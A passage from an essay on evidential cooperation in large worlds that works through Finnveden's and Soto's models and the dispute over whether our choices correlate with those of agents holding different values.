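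Since the overlaps add up to N × f, the sum of c(i)v(i) is a × N × f, and the sum of c(i)(1 − v(i)) is b × N × (1 − f). The N cancels, which leaves

multiplier = 1 + (b/a) × (1 − f)/f,

threshold for x = f + (b/a) × (1 − f).

The ratio b/a, the *relative correlation*, measures how strongly our choices are evidence about agents who don't share our values, compared with agents who do. In the threshold, f is how much we care about a random civilisation apart from ECL, and (b/a) × (1 − f) is what ECL adds. So ECL adds nothing if b/a is 0, and if b/a is 1 the threshold is 1 for any f, which is the equal weighting that Oesterheld derived for agents who all choose alike.

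### A case with ten civilisations

In an example with ten civilisations, one shares our values completely (v = 1), and our influence on it is 0.03. The other nine want things we don't care about (v = 0), and our influence on each is 0.01.

The average overlap f is 0.1. Our total influence is 0.03 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.12, of which 0.03 is on the civilisation that shares our values. The multiplier is therefore 0.12/0.03 = 4, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The other formula gives the same answer, since b/a is one third and 1 + ⅓ × 9 = 4.

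To see where the 4 comes from, let each of the ten stand for a billion civilisations, and suppose we could benefit our own values by 0.3 units. Without ECL, we would do that, because the random benefit is worth only 0.1 units to us on average. With ECL, choosing our own values is evidence that 30 million other civilisations that share them do the same, which is worth 9 million units to us. It is also evidence that another 90 million serve goals we don't care about. Choosing the random benefit instead is evidence that all 120 million do the same, which is worth 12 million units to us, at an average of 0.1 each. So we should choose the random benefit.

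The multiplier depends on the number of civilisations. With only ten, our own act would outweigh the evidence it gives about what others do, and the multiplier would be about 1.09. With 1,000 civilisations in the same proportions, it would be 3.25, and with 10,000 it would be 3.9. If every influence were a thousand times weaker, it would take 10 million civilisations to reach 3.9. Once there are enough civilisations, the absolute strength of our influence no longer matters, because halving every c(i) halves both sums and leaves the multiplier unchanged.

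### Finnveden's guesses

Finnveden needs f and b/a to get a figure for the real universe. He leaves out civilisations that care only about their own surroundings and those controlled by *misaligned AI* (AI whose values differ greatly from what its creators intended).

His estimate of f depends on what his own values would turn out to be if he thought about them for long enough. He gives a one-in-three chance that they would be fairly simple, such as a form of hedonistic utilitarianism, which values only pleasure and the absence of suffering. In that case, he guesses that a third of evolved civilisations with universe-wide values want the same thing. He gives a two-in-three chance that his values would be complex and depend on accidents of human evolution. He would then value benefits to evolved aliens at 10% of benefits to his own values. Taking the average,

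f = ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅔ × 10%, or about 18%.

He says he feels "pretty clueless" about b/a and picks one third. The multiplier is then

1 + ⅓ × 0.82/0.18, or about 2.5,

and the threshold for x rises from 0.18 to 0.45.

Finnveden calls these numbers "terrible". He suspects that more thought would lead him to a multiplier between 1.5 and 10. The table shows how the multiplier varies, with the threshold for x in brackets.

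| Average overlap, f | b/a = 1% | b/a = 10% | b/a = ⅓ | b/a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 (0.02) | 10.9 (0.11) | 34 (0.34) | 100 (1) |
| 10% | 1.1 (0.11) | 1.9 (0.19) | 4.0 (0.40) | 10 (1) |
| 18% | 1.05 (0.19) | 1.5 (0.26) | 2.5 (0.45) | 5.6 (1) |
| 50% | 1.01 (0.51) | 1.1 (0.55) | 1.3 (0.67) | 2 (1) |
| 80% | 1.00 (0.80) | 1.03 (0.82) | 1.08 (0.87) | 1.25 (1) |

ECL adds little for people who already care a lot about aliens' values. If someone's average overlap is 80%, ECL can raise the weight she gives other civilisations to 100% at most, which multiplies her concern for them by 1.25. But ECL could make aliens tens of times more important to someone who hardly cares about them for their own sake.

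A large multiplier doesn't mean that broad benefits are worth a lot. With b/a at one third, the person with an overlap of 1% gets a multiplier of 34 but ends up valuing broad benefits at only 0.34. The person with an overlap of 50% gets a multiplier of only 1.3 but values them at 0.67. As f gets close to zero, the multiplier grows without limit, while the threshold only approaches b/a, so I think the threshold is usually the better number to look at.

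Finnveden writes in *Implications of ECL* that his range depends a good deal on his intuition that we would care a bit about alien values even without ECL. He would also be surprised if ECL led us to give random alien values more than half the weight of our own, which rules out much of the table. With f at 18%, a threshold of at most 0.5 means a multiplier of at most about 2.8. A multiplier of 10 would require f to be 5% or less. The upper end of his range therefore applies to people who start out caring much less about aliens than he does.

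The left-hand column applies if DiGiovanni is right that we correlate far more with agents who share our values. In that column, ECL makes almost no difference except to people with a very small f, and they still end up caring very little.

### Averaging over uncertainty

Finnveden averages his two hypotheses about his own values before applying the formula, though he says this way of handling moral uncertainty is "by no means obvious". He could instead apply the formula to each hypothesis first. This gives a multiplier of 1.67 and a threshold of 0.56 if his values are simple (f = 1/3), and a multiplier of 4 and a threshold of 0.4 if they are complex (f = 1/10).

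Averaging the two thresholds, weighted by his confidence in each hypothesis, gives 0.45 again. But averaging the two multipliers the same way gives 3.2 instead of 2.5. The higher figure is misleading because it averages percentage increases on two different baselines, which is another reason to prefer the threshold.

When we are uncertain about correlations, we should calculate the relative correlation from our expected influence on each group, rather than average the relative correlations themselves. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Under the first, we have 1% influence on every civilisation, whatever its values. Under the second, we have 9% influence on civilisations that share our values and none on the rest. Our expected influence is then 5% on those that share our values and 0.5% on those that don't, so the relative correlation is 0.1. Averaging the relative correlations under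 the two theories, 1 and 0, would give 0.5. If f is 10%, that mistake raises the multiplier from 1.9 to 5.5.

The second theory counts for more here because it gives us more influence. The effect can also go the other way, if the theories that give us a lot of influence are ones on which values make little difference. But showing that our influence is strong isn't enough. One of the texts Finnveden cites on b/a argues for acting as if we correlate with agents who aren't exact copies of us. A reader who commented on Finnveden's article objected that such agents could still share our values, in which case we would have no new reason to do anything except pursue those values.

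### Do other civilisations face the same choice?

In the model, other civilisations have options like ours. Each can benefit its own values by x units or those of a random civilisation by 1 unit. These options need only be similar in an abstract sense. For example, we might be choosing how to divide effort between giving AI our own values and making it cooperative, while a civilisation with no AI faces a similar choice about other projects. Finnveden finds the assumption of similar options "a bit shaky" but good enough for a first attempt.

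If a civilisation has no analogous choice, its c(i) is zero, and it drops out of both sums. Civilisations with purely local values also drop out, because they lack our reason for thinking about ECL, which is to benefit universe-wide values. Finnveden finds this reassuring, because the multiplier doesn't change if we discover any number of civilisations that we can't influence.

The multiplier does change if the civilisations with no analogous choice mostly hold values different from ours. In the ten-civilisation case, suppose that six of the nine with other values have no analogous choice. Our total influence then falls from 0.12 to 0.06, and the multiplier from 4 to 2. This could easily happen if a civilisation's values affect which opportunities it has or notices.

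The threshold is more sensitive than the multiplier to which civilisations might benefit. Suppose we add ten civilisations that we have no influence on and whose goals we don't care about. The multiplier stays at 4, but a random benefit now has a one-in-two chance of going to one of the added civilisations, so f falls to 0.05 and the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Finnveden's threshold of 0.45 similarly assumes that the benefits go only to evolved civilisations with universe-wide values. If half of the benefits went to civilisations that share neither our values nor our choices, the threshold would be about 0.23. The multiplier would still be 2.5, but it would apply to a smaller amount.

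Finnveden's figure is for someone with a typical opportunity to help, but opportunities may be unequal. Suppose that we can provide a random civilisation with 1 unit, but that the civilisations we correlate with can provide only 0.7 for the same sacrifice. With Finnveden's other numbers, our threshold is then 0.7 × 0.45, or about 0.32. The threshold depends on how much good the others can do, rather than how much we can, because in a large enough world nearly all of the benefit we can expect comes from what they do.

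Deciding what counts as a unit is also difficult. Without ECL, we don't need to compare units between minds, because v(i) measures only how much *we* care about what happens to another civilisation's values. With ECL we do, because another civilisation's choice is analogous to ours only if it gives up about as much by its own standards as we do by ours. Judging that requires a way to compare the two, and the cake game showed how much can depend on the method.

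### Broad benefits and opposed values

Modelling a broad benefit as one unit to one random civilisation is conservative, because some benefits reach many value systems at once, and one agent's enjoyment of them takes nothing from another's. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. It is in each person's own interest to choose the simulations, but everyone is better off if they all choose what everyone values. Forethought tentatively suggests encouraging ECL as one way to get people to do so.

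Finnveden's model can include interventions that benefit several civilisations at once. If an intervention gives a full unit to each of k civilisations, the value of our act and the value of the others' acts are both multiplied by k. With his guesses, benefiting three civilisations by one unit each is worth giving up 3 × 0.45, or about 1.36, units of what we want ourselves.

Civilisations that want the opposite of what we want are harder to include. Finnveden doesn't discuss them, but their overlap with us would be negative. Suppose one of the nine civilisations in the example has v = −1. A random benefit is then as likely to help our opponents as to help those who agree with us, so it is worth nothing to us on average. Evidence that millions of others hand out random benefits is worth nothing either. The threshold is therefore zero, even though our influence on civilisations with other values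 is as strong as before. Cooperation could still be worthwhile, but only with benefits chosen to serve some of these values without advancing any that we oppose. So a broad intervention needs to do more than give power or resources to whoever happens to be there.

Another problem is that similar agents may make the same mistakes. Finnveden works with expected values, but the actual results may be far from them even with so many agents. A reader's comment on Nguyen and Aldred's *ECL potential objections and FAQ* explains why. Agents whose choices are correlated tend to be biased in the same directions, and some facts, such as how difficult it is to align AI, may be much the same everywhere. If a supposedly broad benefit has a 20% chance of doing harm for a reason we have overlooked, similar agents have probably overlooked it too, and the harm would occur everywhere at once. One therefore has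 to calculate the expected value separately for each possibility about these shared facts, and then combine the results.

### Distant AIs

Finnveden's figure of 2.5 includes only evolved civilisations. If our choices are also evidence about what distant misaligned AIs do, then Σ c(i) is larger, and broad benefits are worth more. But he argues that including the AIs would at most double the figure, because he doesn't expect civilisations run by misaligned AI to be much more numerous than evolved ones, and he thinks the case for cooperating with the AIs is weaker.

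For example, suppose there are also ten AI civilisations with values unlike ours. If our average influence on them were the same as on the ten evolved civilisations, our total influence would double from 0.12 to 0.24, and the multiplier would rise from 4 to 8. If that average were 0.005, the multiplier would be about 5.7. Any AIs that did share our values would also increase the denominator, which would lower the multiplier.

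But the limit depends on the number of AIs. With a hundred AI civilisations instead of ten, and an influence of only 0.005 on each, the multiplier would be more than 20. Finnveden's claim that AIs make little difference therefore depends partly on a guess about how often civilisations lose control of their AI.

He also considers minds that neither evolved nor were designed by anything that evolved. He thinks the two categories are fairly natural, since intelligent creatures first evolve and then design others, which may or may not share their goals. Very different parts of the universe don't affect the calculation if nobody there tries to help or harm anyone like us. But if most of an intervention's benefits occurred there, the calculation would leave them out.

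### Infinite worlds

The model assumes a finite number of civilisations, N. In an infinite universe, Σ c(i) and Σ c(i)v(i) may both be infinite, in which case their ratio is undefined.

In a footnote, Finnveden suggests defining a *measure* over the infinitely many civilisations, which gives each group of civilisations a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. He expects the rest of the mathematics to hold, with f, a and b becoming weighted averages. This suits his formula because the multiplier depends only on averages, which can be finite even when the totals aren't.

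If infinitely many civilisations share our values and infinitely many don't, with the same influences as before, the multiplier depends on the measure. Suppose we list all the civilisations so that each one that shares our values is followed by nine that don't. The multiplier over any long stretch of the list is then close to 4. If we instead list the same civilisations alternately, one that shares our values and then one that doesn't, the multiplier is about 1.33.

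In a single infinite space, distance provides a natural order. One can calculate the ratio within larger and larger spheres around the Earth and see what value it approaches, much like the test of growing regions that MacAskill and colleagues use for the Evidentialist's Wager. If space contains roughly the same mixture of civilisations everywhere, the ratio approaches 4. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, one could weight the branches by their usual quantum probabilities. Eternal inflation is harder because cosmologists haven't agreed on how to weight its infinitely many universes, a question known as the measure problem.

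Another fix is to care less about things the farther away they are, so that the totals stay finite. That would undermine ECL, which depends on caring about what happens throughout the universe.

*Modal realism*, the view that every possible world exists in the same way as ours, describes the most extreme kind of large world and makes it harder to compare the value of actions. Oesterheld points out that if everything happens somewhere, then it happens whatever we do, and no action seems better than another. A measure that weights the worlds would help only if our choices could somehow affect how much weight the better ones have.

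In practice, I think the measure problem makes the multiplier less certain but doesn't give us a reason to set it to 1. The multiplier was already uncertain, because nobody knows f or b/a to within a factor of three.

### Soto's model

Finnveden's model isolates the effect of ECL, but someone deciding what to work on also needs to know how that effect compares with an intervention's other effects. Soto (2024) builds a model for this comparison in *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions*, mostly replicating unpublished work by Hjalmar Wijk and Tristan Cook. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

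The model compares three kinds of work:

- alignment work, which makes it more likely that an AGI has our values,
- cooperation work for the case where the AGI does have our values, and
- cooperation work for the case where it doesn't.

The AGIs share the world with others and bargain with them. The value of the future lies between the best and worst possible bargaining outcomes for agents with our values. Alignment work increases the share of agents with our values. The model gives cooperation no value of its own, so cooperation work matters only because it makes good bargains more likely.

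Before adding ECL, Soto finds that if AGIs deal with each kind of agent in proportion to its numbers, the best policy is to work on making the most likely kind of AGI cooperative. For example, if our AGI has a 30% chance of having our values, cooperation work for the case where it doesn't is worth 70/30, or about 2.3 times as much, as long as both are equally easy. This could change if AGIs deal mostly with others that share their values.

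To add ECL, Soto has to move from AGIs to the civilisations that build them, because those are the agents whose choices might resemble ours. Let F be the share of AGIs with our values, s the share of *civilisations* with our values, and p the chance that a civilisation succeeds in giving its AGI its own values, which he takes to be the same everywhere. An AGI can have our values because a civilisation that shares them succeeded. Or a civilisation with other values may have failed and produced an AGI with our values by chance, which Soto assumes happens in a fraction F of such failures. This gives

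F = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p) × F.

If F is 10% and p is 50%, then s is about 11%. The equation has a sensible solution only when F is no larger than p. If AGIs with our values were more common than successful alignment, s would have to be negative or greater than 1.

Soto then guesses two correlations. αV is how much more likely a random civilisation with our values is to do a given kind of work if we do it, and α¬V is the same for a civilisation without our values. These have the same role as a and b in Finnveden's model. Suppose that cooperation work for the misaligned case raises the chance that a misaligned AGI cooperates by t. Our doing this work is evidence of a further change in the share of cooperative AGIs among those without our values, equal to

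t × (1 − p) × [s × αV + (1 − s) × α¬V × (1 − F)].

The factor 1 − p is there because the work matters only in civilisations that fail to align their AGI. The last factor, 1 − F, leaves out the misaligned AGIs that happen to have our values.

With correlations of 0.03 and 0.01, as in the ten-civilisation case, the two terms in the square brackets are about 0.0033 and 0.008. So about 70% of the evidential benefit comes from civilisations that don't share our values, even though our correlation with each of them is only a third as strong. The evidential benefit also exceeds the direct benefit of our own work if our AGI makes up less than about 1% of all agents. Across a whole universe, its share would be far smaller, so Finnveden can ignore the direct benefit.

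Soto compares three kinds of work and makes a correction that Finnveden, with only two options, doesn't need. Our estimates of how common cooperative AGIs are already include a guess about how much work other civilisations do. If we learn that they do more of one kind of work than we thought, we should expect them to do less of the others. Soto therefore assumes that each unit of evidence for one kind of work is also half a unit of evidence *against* each of the other two. Choosing cooperation work is then evidence that other civilisations, including those that share our values, do less alignment work.

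Adding small positive correlations dominated the results less than he had expected, but it was decisive in many cases. The effect may have been smaller partly because the correlations also raise the value of alignment work, since civilisations that share our values would do more of it. Alignment work gains less from civilisations with different values, because aligning their AGIs produces more AGIs with their values.

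Soto doesn't give a single multiplier comparable to Finnveden's 2.5. He reports that in his more complex models, which he describes only briefly, cooperation work can compete with alignment work under reasonable uncertainty. Strong opinions about how AGIs acquire their values can reverse this. He is also unsure whether a choice like ours provides enough evidence to learn anything about other civilisations, because the choice may depend on accidents of our history. If α¬V were zero and αV stayed at 0.03, the evidential benefit of cooperation work in the example would fall by about 70%.

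## Do our choices tell us anything about agents with other values?

Finnveden and Soto both had to guess the ratio of how much evidence our choices give us about agents with different values to how much they give us about agents who share our values. Most of the disagreement about ECL is over this ratio. If it is close to 0, someone can accept both a large universe and evidential decision theory and still have almost no new reason to help anyone.

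Nguyen and Aldred point out that in a large enough universe, even a slight influence on each agent adds up to a large total effect. They conclude that ECL needn't be a *Pascal's mugging*, an argument in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff decides what we should do. They are right about the total, but whether we should help agents with other values depends on whose choices we influence.

### What large numbers can and can't do

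Suppose a billion agents hold 100 equally common value systems, with 10 million agents holding each. Every agent can produce either 1 unit of what she wants or g units for a value system picked at random from the 100. Each agent cares only about her own values.

Suppose first that our choice makes every other agent 1 percentage point more likely to choose the same way. If we look after our own values, we should expect 100,000 more of the agents who share them to do the same, which is worth 100,000 units to us. More agents with other values will also look after their own, but we gain nothing from that. If we help other values instead, we should expect 10 million more helpers, and one in a hundred of them will choose our values to help. That is worth 100,000 × g units to us, so helping breaks even when g is 1.

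Suppose the shift is still 1 point for agents who share our values but only 0.1 points for everyone else. Looking after ourselves is worth 100,000 units, as before. Helping brings 100,000 extra helpers who share our values and 990,000 who don't. A hundredth of the help from both groups reaches our values, so helping is worth 10,900 × g units. Helping is better only if it is about nine times as efficient as looking after ourselves.

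| Shift in agents with other values | Extra helpers with other values | Units reaching our values if we help | Efficiency (g) at which helping breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,900,000 | 100,000 × g | 1 |
| 0.5 points | 4,950,000 | 50,500 × g | 2.0 |
| 0.1 points | 990,000 | 10,900 × g | 9.2 |
| 0.01 points | 99,000 | 1,990 × g | 50 |
| None | 0 | 1,000 × g | 100 |

A universe a million times larger would multiply the two middle columns by a million and leave the last column unchanged. Large numbers of agents do make our own local act negligible, since it contributes one unit against 100,000. But they can't make up for a weak *relative* correlation, because there are also more agents who share our values, and each of them gives something up when she helps.

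Nguyen and Aldred remark in passing that our influence on exact copies has no bearing on what we should do, because copies share our values. That is true when we are only deciding how best to pursue a shared goal. But when we are deciding whether to help agents with other values, we also have to count what our copies would sacrifice by helping.

In the donation game, the influence needed for cooperation shrank as the number of players grew because each C gave $2 to every other player. A single C among a million players produced about $2 million. But a larger universe doesn't give an agent more resources, so her help benefits many others only if many others want the same thing.

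If every agent has unique values, the number of agents doesn't affect whether helping is worthwhile. Suppose there are n other agents and our choice raises each one's probability of helping by c. We can expect n × c more helpers, but each picks us with probability 1/n, so we gain c × g units and give up 1. If c is 1 percentage point, help has to be more than 100 times as efficient for us to come out ahead, whatever n is. Since no other agent shares our values, our choice doesn't lead any such agent to give something up, so the absolute strength of our influence matters rather than the relative strength.

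### The case for correlation across values

Oesterheld expects a useful correlation mainly because the argument for ECL is the same whatever one's values are. The suffering reducer considers the size of the universe, the agents who reason as she does, and how much good she could do for others while giving up little. The art lover can go through the same steps with "art" in place of "suffering", and each inference is just as strong or weak. If the argument is what persuades the suffering reducer to help, her decision is evidence about anyone else it might persuade.

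This requires that agents with very different goals can reason alike. Oesterheld thinks they can, and he agrees with Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

The thesis is about which agents could exist, so ways of reasoning and values may still be correlated among the agents who actually exist. Height and weight, for example, can vary independently in principle, and there are plenty of short, heavy people, but learning a person's height still tells you something about their weight.

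People who disagree about ethics often agree about decision theory, which shows that a difference in values needn't prevent similar reasoning. Some supporters of ECL think that following the same decision theory is enough for one agent's choice to be substantial evidence about another's. But the people who agree are all human, and many of them read the same books and talk to each other. Their agreement is weaker evidence about aliens, who may differ from us in their values and in nearly everything else.

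### The case against

DiGiovanni addresses his criticism to people who endorse a non-causal decision theory and asks whether ECL should change what they do. He is sceptical that it should for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. In a later note, he wrote that the critique "basically holds up", though he now considers other mistakes in how people think about rationality more important.

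Jim Buhler defends a similar view in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (Buhler, 2023). He warns that he stated his views more strongly than he held them and that they might since have changed, and he considers DiGiovanni's version of the case better than his own. But he sets out the steps of his argument in enough detail to test them.

Buhler fully accepts that humans should engage in ECL in theory, and doubts only that it should alter anyone's priorities in practice. He calls two agents *decision-entangled* if one's choice is evidence about the other's, and he thinks this takes much more than a shared decision theory. Entangled agents need:

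- compatible decision theories,
- ways of processing information that are similar enough to lead them from the same inputs to the same beliefs about whether they are entangled, and
- compatible evidence to begin with.

He illustrates how demanding this is with Alice, who wants to prevent extreme suffering in the future and has just been convinced by a talk on ECL. If she hears the same fact on two different days, she may draw different conclusions because of her mood, or because the second speaker has a different voice or a higher status. A small difference could have a large effect on her final decision. So even Alice on another day may not be entangled with Alice today.

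An agent who resembles Alice closely enough to be entangled with her probably has a similar background, which will probably have given the agent similar values. Similarly, two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. Unrelated species do sometimes evolve the same features, but such close resemblance between them is much rarer. Buhler thinks it is rarer still for minds with unrelated origins to meet all three conditions.

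A few entangled agents may have values different from Alice's. But Buhler argues that they could have come to reason like her by only a few narrow paths, and it would be surprising if agents with every kind of values were equally likely to take those paths. This goes against Nguyen and Aldred's hope that even a narrow group of cooperators would have fairly typical values. If Alice promotes the values most common among cooperators in general, she may not help any agent whose choice is linked to hers.

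Fragility alone doesn't support Buhler's conclusion. If Alice's moods make her choice poor evidence about art lovers, they also make it poor evidence about other suffering reducers, and weakening both by the same factor leaves the relative correlation unchanged. Buhler also treats choices as either fully entangled or not entangled at all, which he admits is a simplification. This makes small disturbances look more damaging than they are, since an agent whose moods decide nine choices out of ten can still learn something about others from the tenth.

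So the argument depends on the claim about common origins. That claim is convincing for detailed similarities, such as in temperament or habits of weighing evidence, but less convincing for a short argument that many different minds could find on their own. Two civilisations could both prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers without having anything else in common. ECL falls between these cases because its steps are few and general, but an agent has to judge how plausible each one is. Two careful reasoners may judge differently for reasons that have nothing to do with logic.

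### Where a choice comes from

The disagreement is easier to see in a toy model where each agent's choice has one of three sources. With probability r, she follows the general argument, which gives everyone the same verdict. With probability t, she follows something that only holders of her values share, such as how attractive the compromise looks from their side. Otherwise, her choice is an accident. As far as anyone knows in advance, the general argument and each shared inclination are equally likely to favour helping or not helping.

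If an agent can't tell which source her choice came from, the choice shifts her prediction of what agents with other values will choose by r², and of what agents with her own values will choose by r² + t². Each term is the chance that she and the other agent both drew on a given source.

| General argument, r | Shared inclination, t | Shift in agents with other values | Shift in agents with her values | Relative correlation |
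|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 9 points | 10 points | 0.9 |
| 10% | 30% | 1 point | 10 points | 0.1 |

With 100 equally common value systems, help has to be only 1.1 times as efficient in the first case, but about 9 times as efficient in the second. Oesterheld's argument fits a world like the first, and DiGiovanni's and Buhler's arguments fit a world like the second. Neither side has measured anything that corresponds to r or t.

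The model also suggests that an agent's knowledge of her own motives matters. Suppose r is 10%, t is 30%, and she can tell she is following the general argument. Any other agent has a 10% chance of following it too, whatever its values. Her influence on both groups is then 10 points, and the relative correlation rises from 0.1 to 1. If she notices instead that she likes the compromise because it suits her values, her influence is 30 points on agents who share them and zero on the rest.

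Defenders of EDT use the same reasoning in the chewing-gum case, and it supports Gloor's warning about people who adopt a rule because it suits them. But people can rarely separate their motives this neatly. Buhler could also reply that following even a general argument to its conclusion takes the messy kind of judgement that agents with different origins are unlikely to share.

### Total and relevant influence

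An agent may also have influence that she can't use. Suppose a woman gives money away out of kindness. Her gift may be evidence that kind people on other planets, most of whom have never heard of ECL, give too. But if she gives *because* of that evidence, she is no longer deciding as they do, since thoughts about distant agents affect her decision but not theirs. Her choice may then no longer be evidence of what they will do.

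Her *total* acausal influence therefore includes people who never think about such things. Her *relevant* influence is the part she can use deliberately, and it plausibly includes only agents who take acausal influence seriously. An estimate of relative correlation should use relevant influence, which may be much smaller than we would expect from how similar two people are.

Restricting the estimate in this way can raise or lower the relative correlation. Suppose 1% of agents who share our values take acausal reasoning seriously, compared with 0.1% of other agents, and our choice shifts each agent who does by 50 points. The average shift is then 0.5 points among all agents who share our values and 0.05 points among all others, so the relative correlation is only 0.1. But the restriction also removes influence that comes from shared habits and temperament, which may be where agents with the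 same values resemble each other most. If our total influence is 20 points on agents who share our values and 2 points on the rest, but our relevant influence is 1 point on both, the restriction raises the relative correlation from 0.1 to 1.

A reader's comment on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* extends this worry. If you and X are alike except that you practise ECL and X doesn't, practising it may break the correlation you were relying on. You need a reason to think that the correlation still holds once you have both taken it into account, and the reader suspects that finding one would look a lot like the mutual modelling in acausal trade. A reply in the same discussion accepts that ECL often involves some recursion but says it doesn't have to. You could practise ECL with a rock if you had reason to believe that the rock was more likely to fall given a certain choice of yours. This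 would be an odd belief, but the reasoning doesn't require the rock to predict anybody.

Followers of functional decision theory also need to know which other decisions are outputs of the same procedure as theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares called working out these dependencies perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The blogger jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that the problem can't be solved as stated, because it requires saying what would follow if a program returned an output that it doesn't return, and jessicata thinks this question isn't well posed. DiGiovanni also doubts that it makes sense to regard oneself as an algorithm, and not only as the particular physical person who is choosing. Nguyen and Aldred note Sylvester Kollin's point that the theory may not recommend the broad cooperation its supporters want from it.

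A follower of EDT avoids this difficulty because she needs only probabilities. But she still has to estimate them, and no theory specifies how much the probability of an alien's choice should depend on her own choice.

### Can agents with different options make the same choice?

Agents who reason alike may still have very different options, so Finnveden thinks of their actions more abstractly. Nguyen and Aldred mention unpublished work concluding that these differences are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant. They disagree with it, mainly because they think agents can make the abstract choice to commit to doing their best from now on for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. They are optimistic that many agents will think of this commitment, that agents can make it, and that all of them are in much the same position when deciding whether to make it.

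If this is right, differences in values also matter less. An agent's values affect which projects she can support and how much she has to give up, but the commitment itself does not refer to any particular agent's values.

A reader who commented on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* found the claim plausible enough to move him somewhat towards ECL, but he was unconvinced. He pointed out that sincerely intending to do something doesn't make one's future self do it. He might make the commitment today and later meet an opportunity that is far better for a broad range of values than for his own. If he takes it, he does so in a particular situation, with particular knowledge, so his choice seems to be evidence about agents who face something similar, and no longer about everyone who once considered the abstract commitment.

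DiGiovanni raises a related question about updateless decision theory, asking one of its supporters why a future self would honour a commitment that no longer serves his aims. Someone who could bind herself would avoid the problem, but humans have only crude ways of doing that, such as spending a lot of time in communities with other values in the hope of coming to care about them. The reader would be wary of irreversibly changing his values because of an argument he might later reject. An ideal agent could commit on condition that she reverts to her old values if the argument turns out to be confused, but people can't do this. A more specific method also makes the decision to use it more unusual, so fewer distant agents are making the same one.

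This seems to be a serious problem for the idea of a single commitment that settles everything. It's less of a problem for someone who only wants to be somewhat more inclined to help others, since many agents could make that choice repeatedly in different situations. But each time, she would have to reconsider how many agents with other values face a similar decision.

Nguyen and Aldred expect limits of this kind. Ways of making decisions may fall into several clusters, with influence within each cluster but none between them. Influence may also fail when an agent knows too much. If a distant superintelligence has already worked out everything that people on Earth do, our actions may be fixed facts from its point of view, so it would learn nothing new about them from its own choice. However closely it resembled us, it would then have no reason to help us as a way of influencing what we do.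 Nguyen and Aldred think updatelessness might help here.

### Could the correlation be negative?

Helping could also be evidence that others *won't* help. Large groups can't have much negative correlation on average, though, for a simple mathematical reason.

Score each of n agents 1 if she helps and 0 if she doesn't. The variance of such a score is at most 1/4. The variance of the total number of helpers is the sum of the n individual variances plus the covariances of all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents, and a variance can't be less than zero. So

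n/4 + n(n − 1) × average covariance ≥ 0,

average covariance ≥ −1/(4(n − 1)).

For a billion agents, the average covariance can't be lower than about −0.00000000025. If each agent is as likely to help as not, one agent's influence on another is four times their covariance, so the average influence among n agents is at least −1/(n − 1). Each agent has n − 1 others to influence, so a typical agent's decision to help is evidence of at most one fewer helper elsewhere. Positive influence has no such limit, and a typical agent's decision could be evidence of millions more helpers.

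The bound applies to averages, so an individual could still be an exception. If everyone else always made the same choice and Dennis always made the opposite one, his choices would be negatively correlated with all of theirs. But very few agents can be in his position, and we have no particular reason to think we are among them.

More importantly, the bound permits negative correlation *between* groups. Suppose half of the agents hold one value system and half hold another, and that agents always make the same choice as those who share their values and never the same choice as the rest. The average covariance is then exactly as low as the bound allows, and each agent's choice has a perfect negative correlation with the choice of everyone whose values differ from hers.

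This is less extreme with more groups. With m equally common value systems and many agents in each, our average influence on agents with other values can't be lower than about −1/(m − 1) times our influence on agents who share our values. For 100 value systems, that is about −1%. Even this would be enough to cancel the benefit of ECL in the example with a billion agents. If our influence is 1 percentage point on the 10 million agents who share our values and −0.0101 points on the other 990 million, we should expect 100,000 more helpers in the first group and 100,000 fewer in the second. The total help we expect then doesn't increase, however efficient the help is.

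A negative correlation of this kind would arise only if whatever leads suffering reducers to cooperate tends to discourage art lovers from doing so. The general argument for ECL doesn't tend to do this, but a particular compromise might, if its terms were so generous to suffering reducers that art lovers were better off refusing. This is another reason to look for terms under which everyone gains.

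Cooperation might also do harm by leading other agents to help values opposed to ours. Staying out wouldn't necessarily protect someone who expects this. Her rule would be to cooperate only if more cooperation in the universe is good by her own values, and similar agents would apply that rule to theirs. If her opponents want exactly the opposite of what she wants, they would judge more cooperation to be good and carry on cooperating. She would suffer the same harm and miss out on help from cooperators. To decide whether cooperation is worthwhile, she has to consider its effect on the whole range of cooperators' values.

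### Betting on correlation

If nobody can estimate these correlations, perhaps an agent should act as though they were strong. Treutlein makes a case for this in a 2018 blog post, *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, which offers one wager for each of the main assumptions behind ECL. The reasoning in each is that our choices have far greater consequences if the assumption is true than if it is false, so we should plan mostly for the case where it is true.

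The first wager favours a large universe and resembles Oesterheld's advice to someone who gives even odds that other civilisations exist. The second favours counting acausal influence, an idea MacAskill and colleagues later developed into the Evidentialist's Wager. The third concerns correlation. Suppose our choices are equally likely to be evidence only about exact copies of us, or about a group a thousand times larger that includes agents who merely resemble us. A thousand times as much is at stake in the second case, so we should act as though it were true.

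This post prompted a reader of Finnveden's article to object that agents who merely resemble us may still share our values. Treutlein himself acknowledges this possibility. The third wager gives us a reason to think that more depends on our choices, but no reason to think that those choices are evidence about agents with other values.

The objection is correct, but one could try to repair the wager by betting directly that our choices correlate with those of agents who have other values. In the example with a billion agents, suppose our choice shifts only those who share our values by 1 percentage point under one theory, and shifts everyone by 1 percentage point under another. The second theory gives us influence over 10 million agents instead of 100,000. By the logic of the third wager, we might expect the second theory to dominate even if it is quite unlikely.

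It doesn't, because the additional helpers divide their help among 100 value systems. Looking after our own values is worth 100,000 units under either theory. If the second theory has probability P, helping is better when

g > 1/(0.01 + 0.99P).

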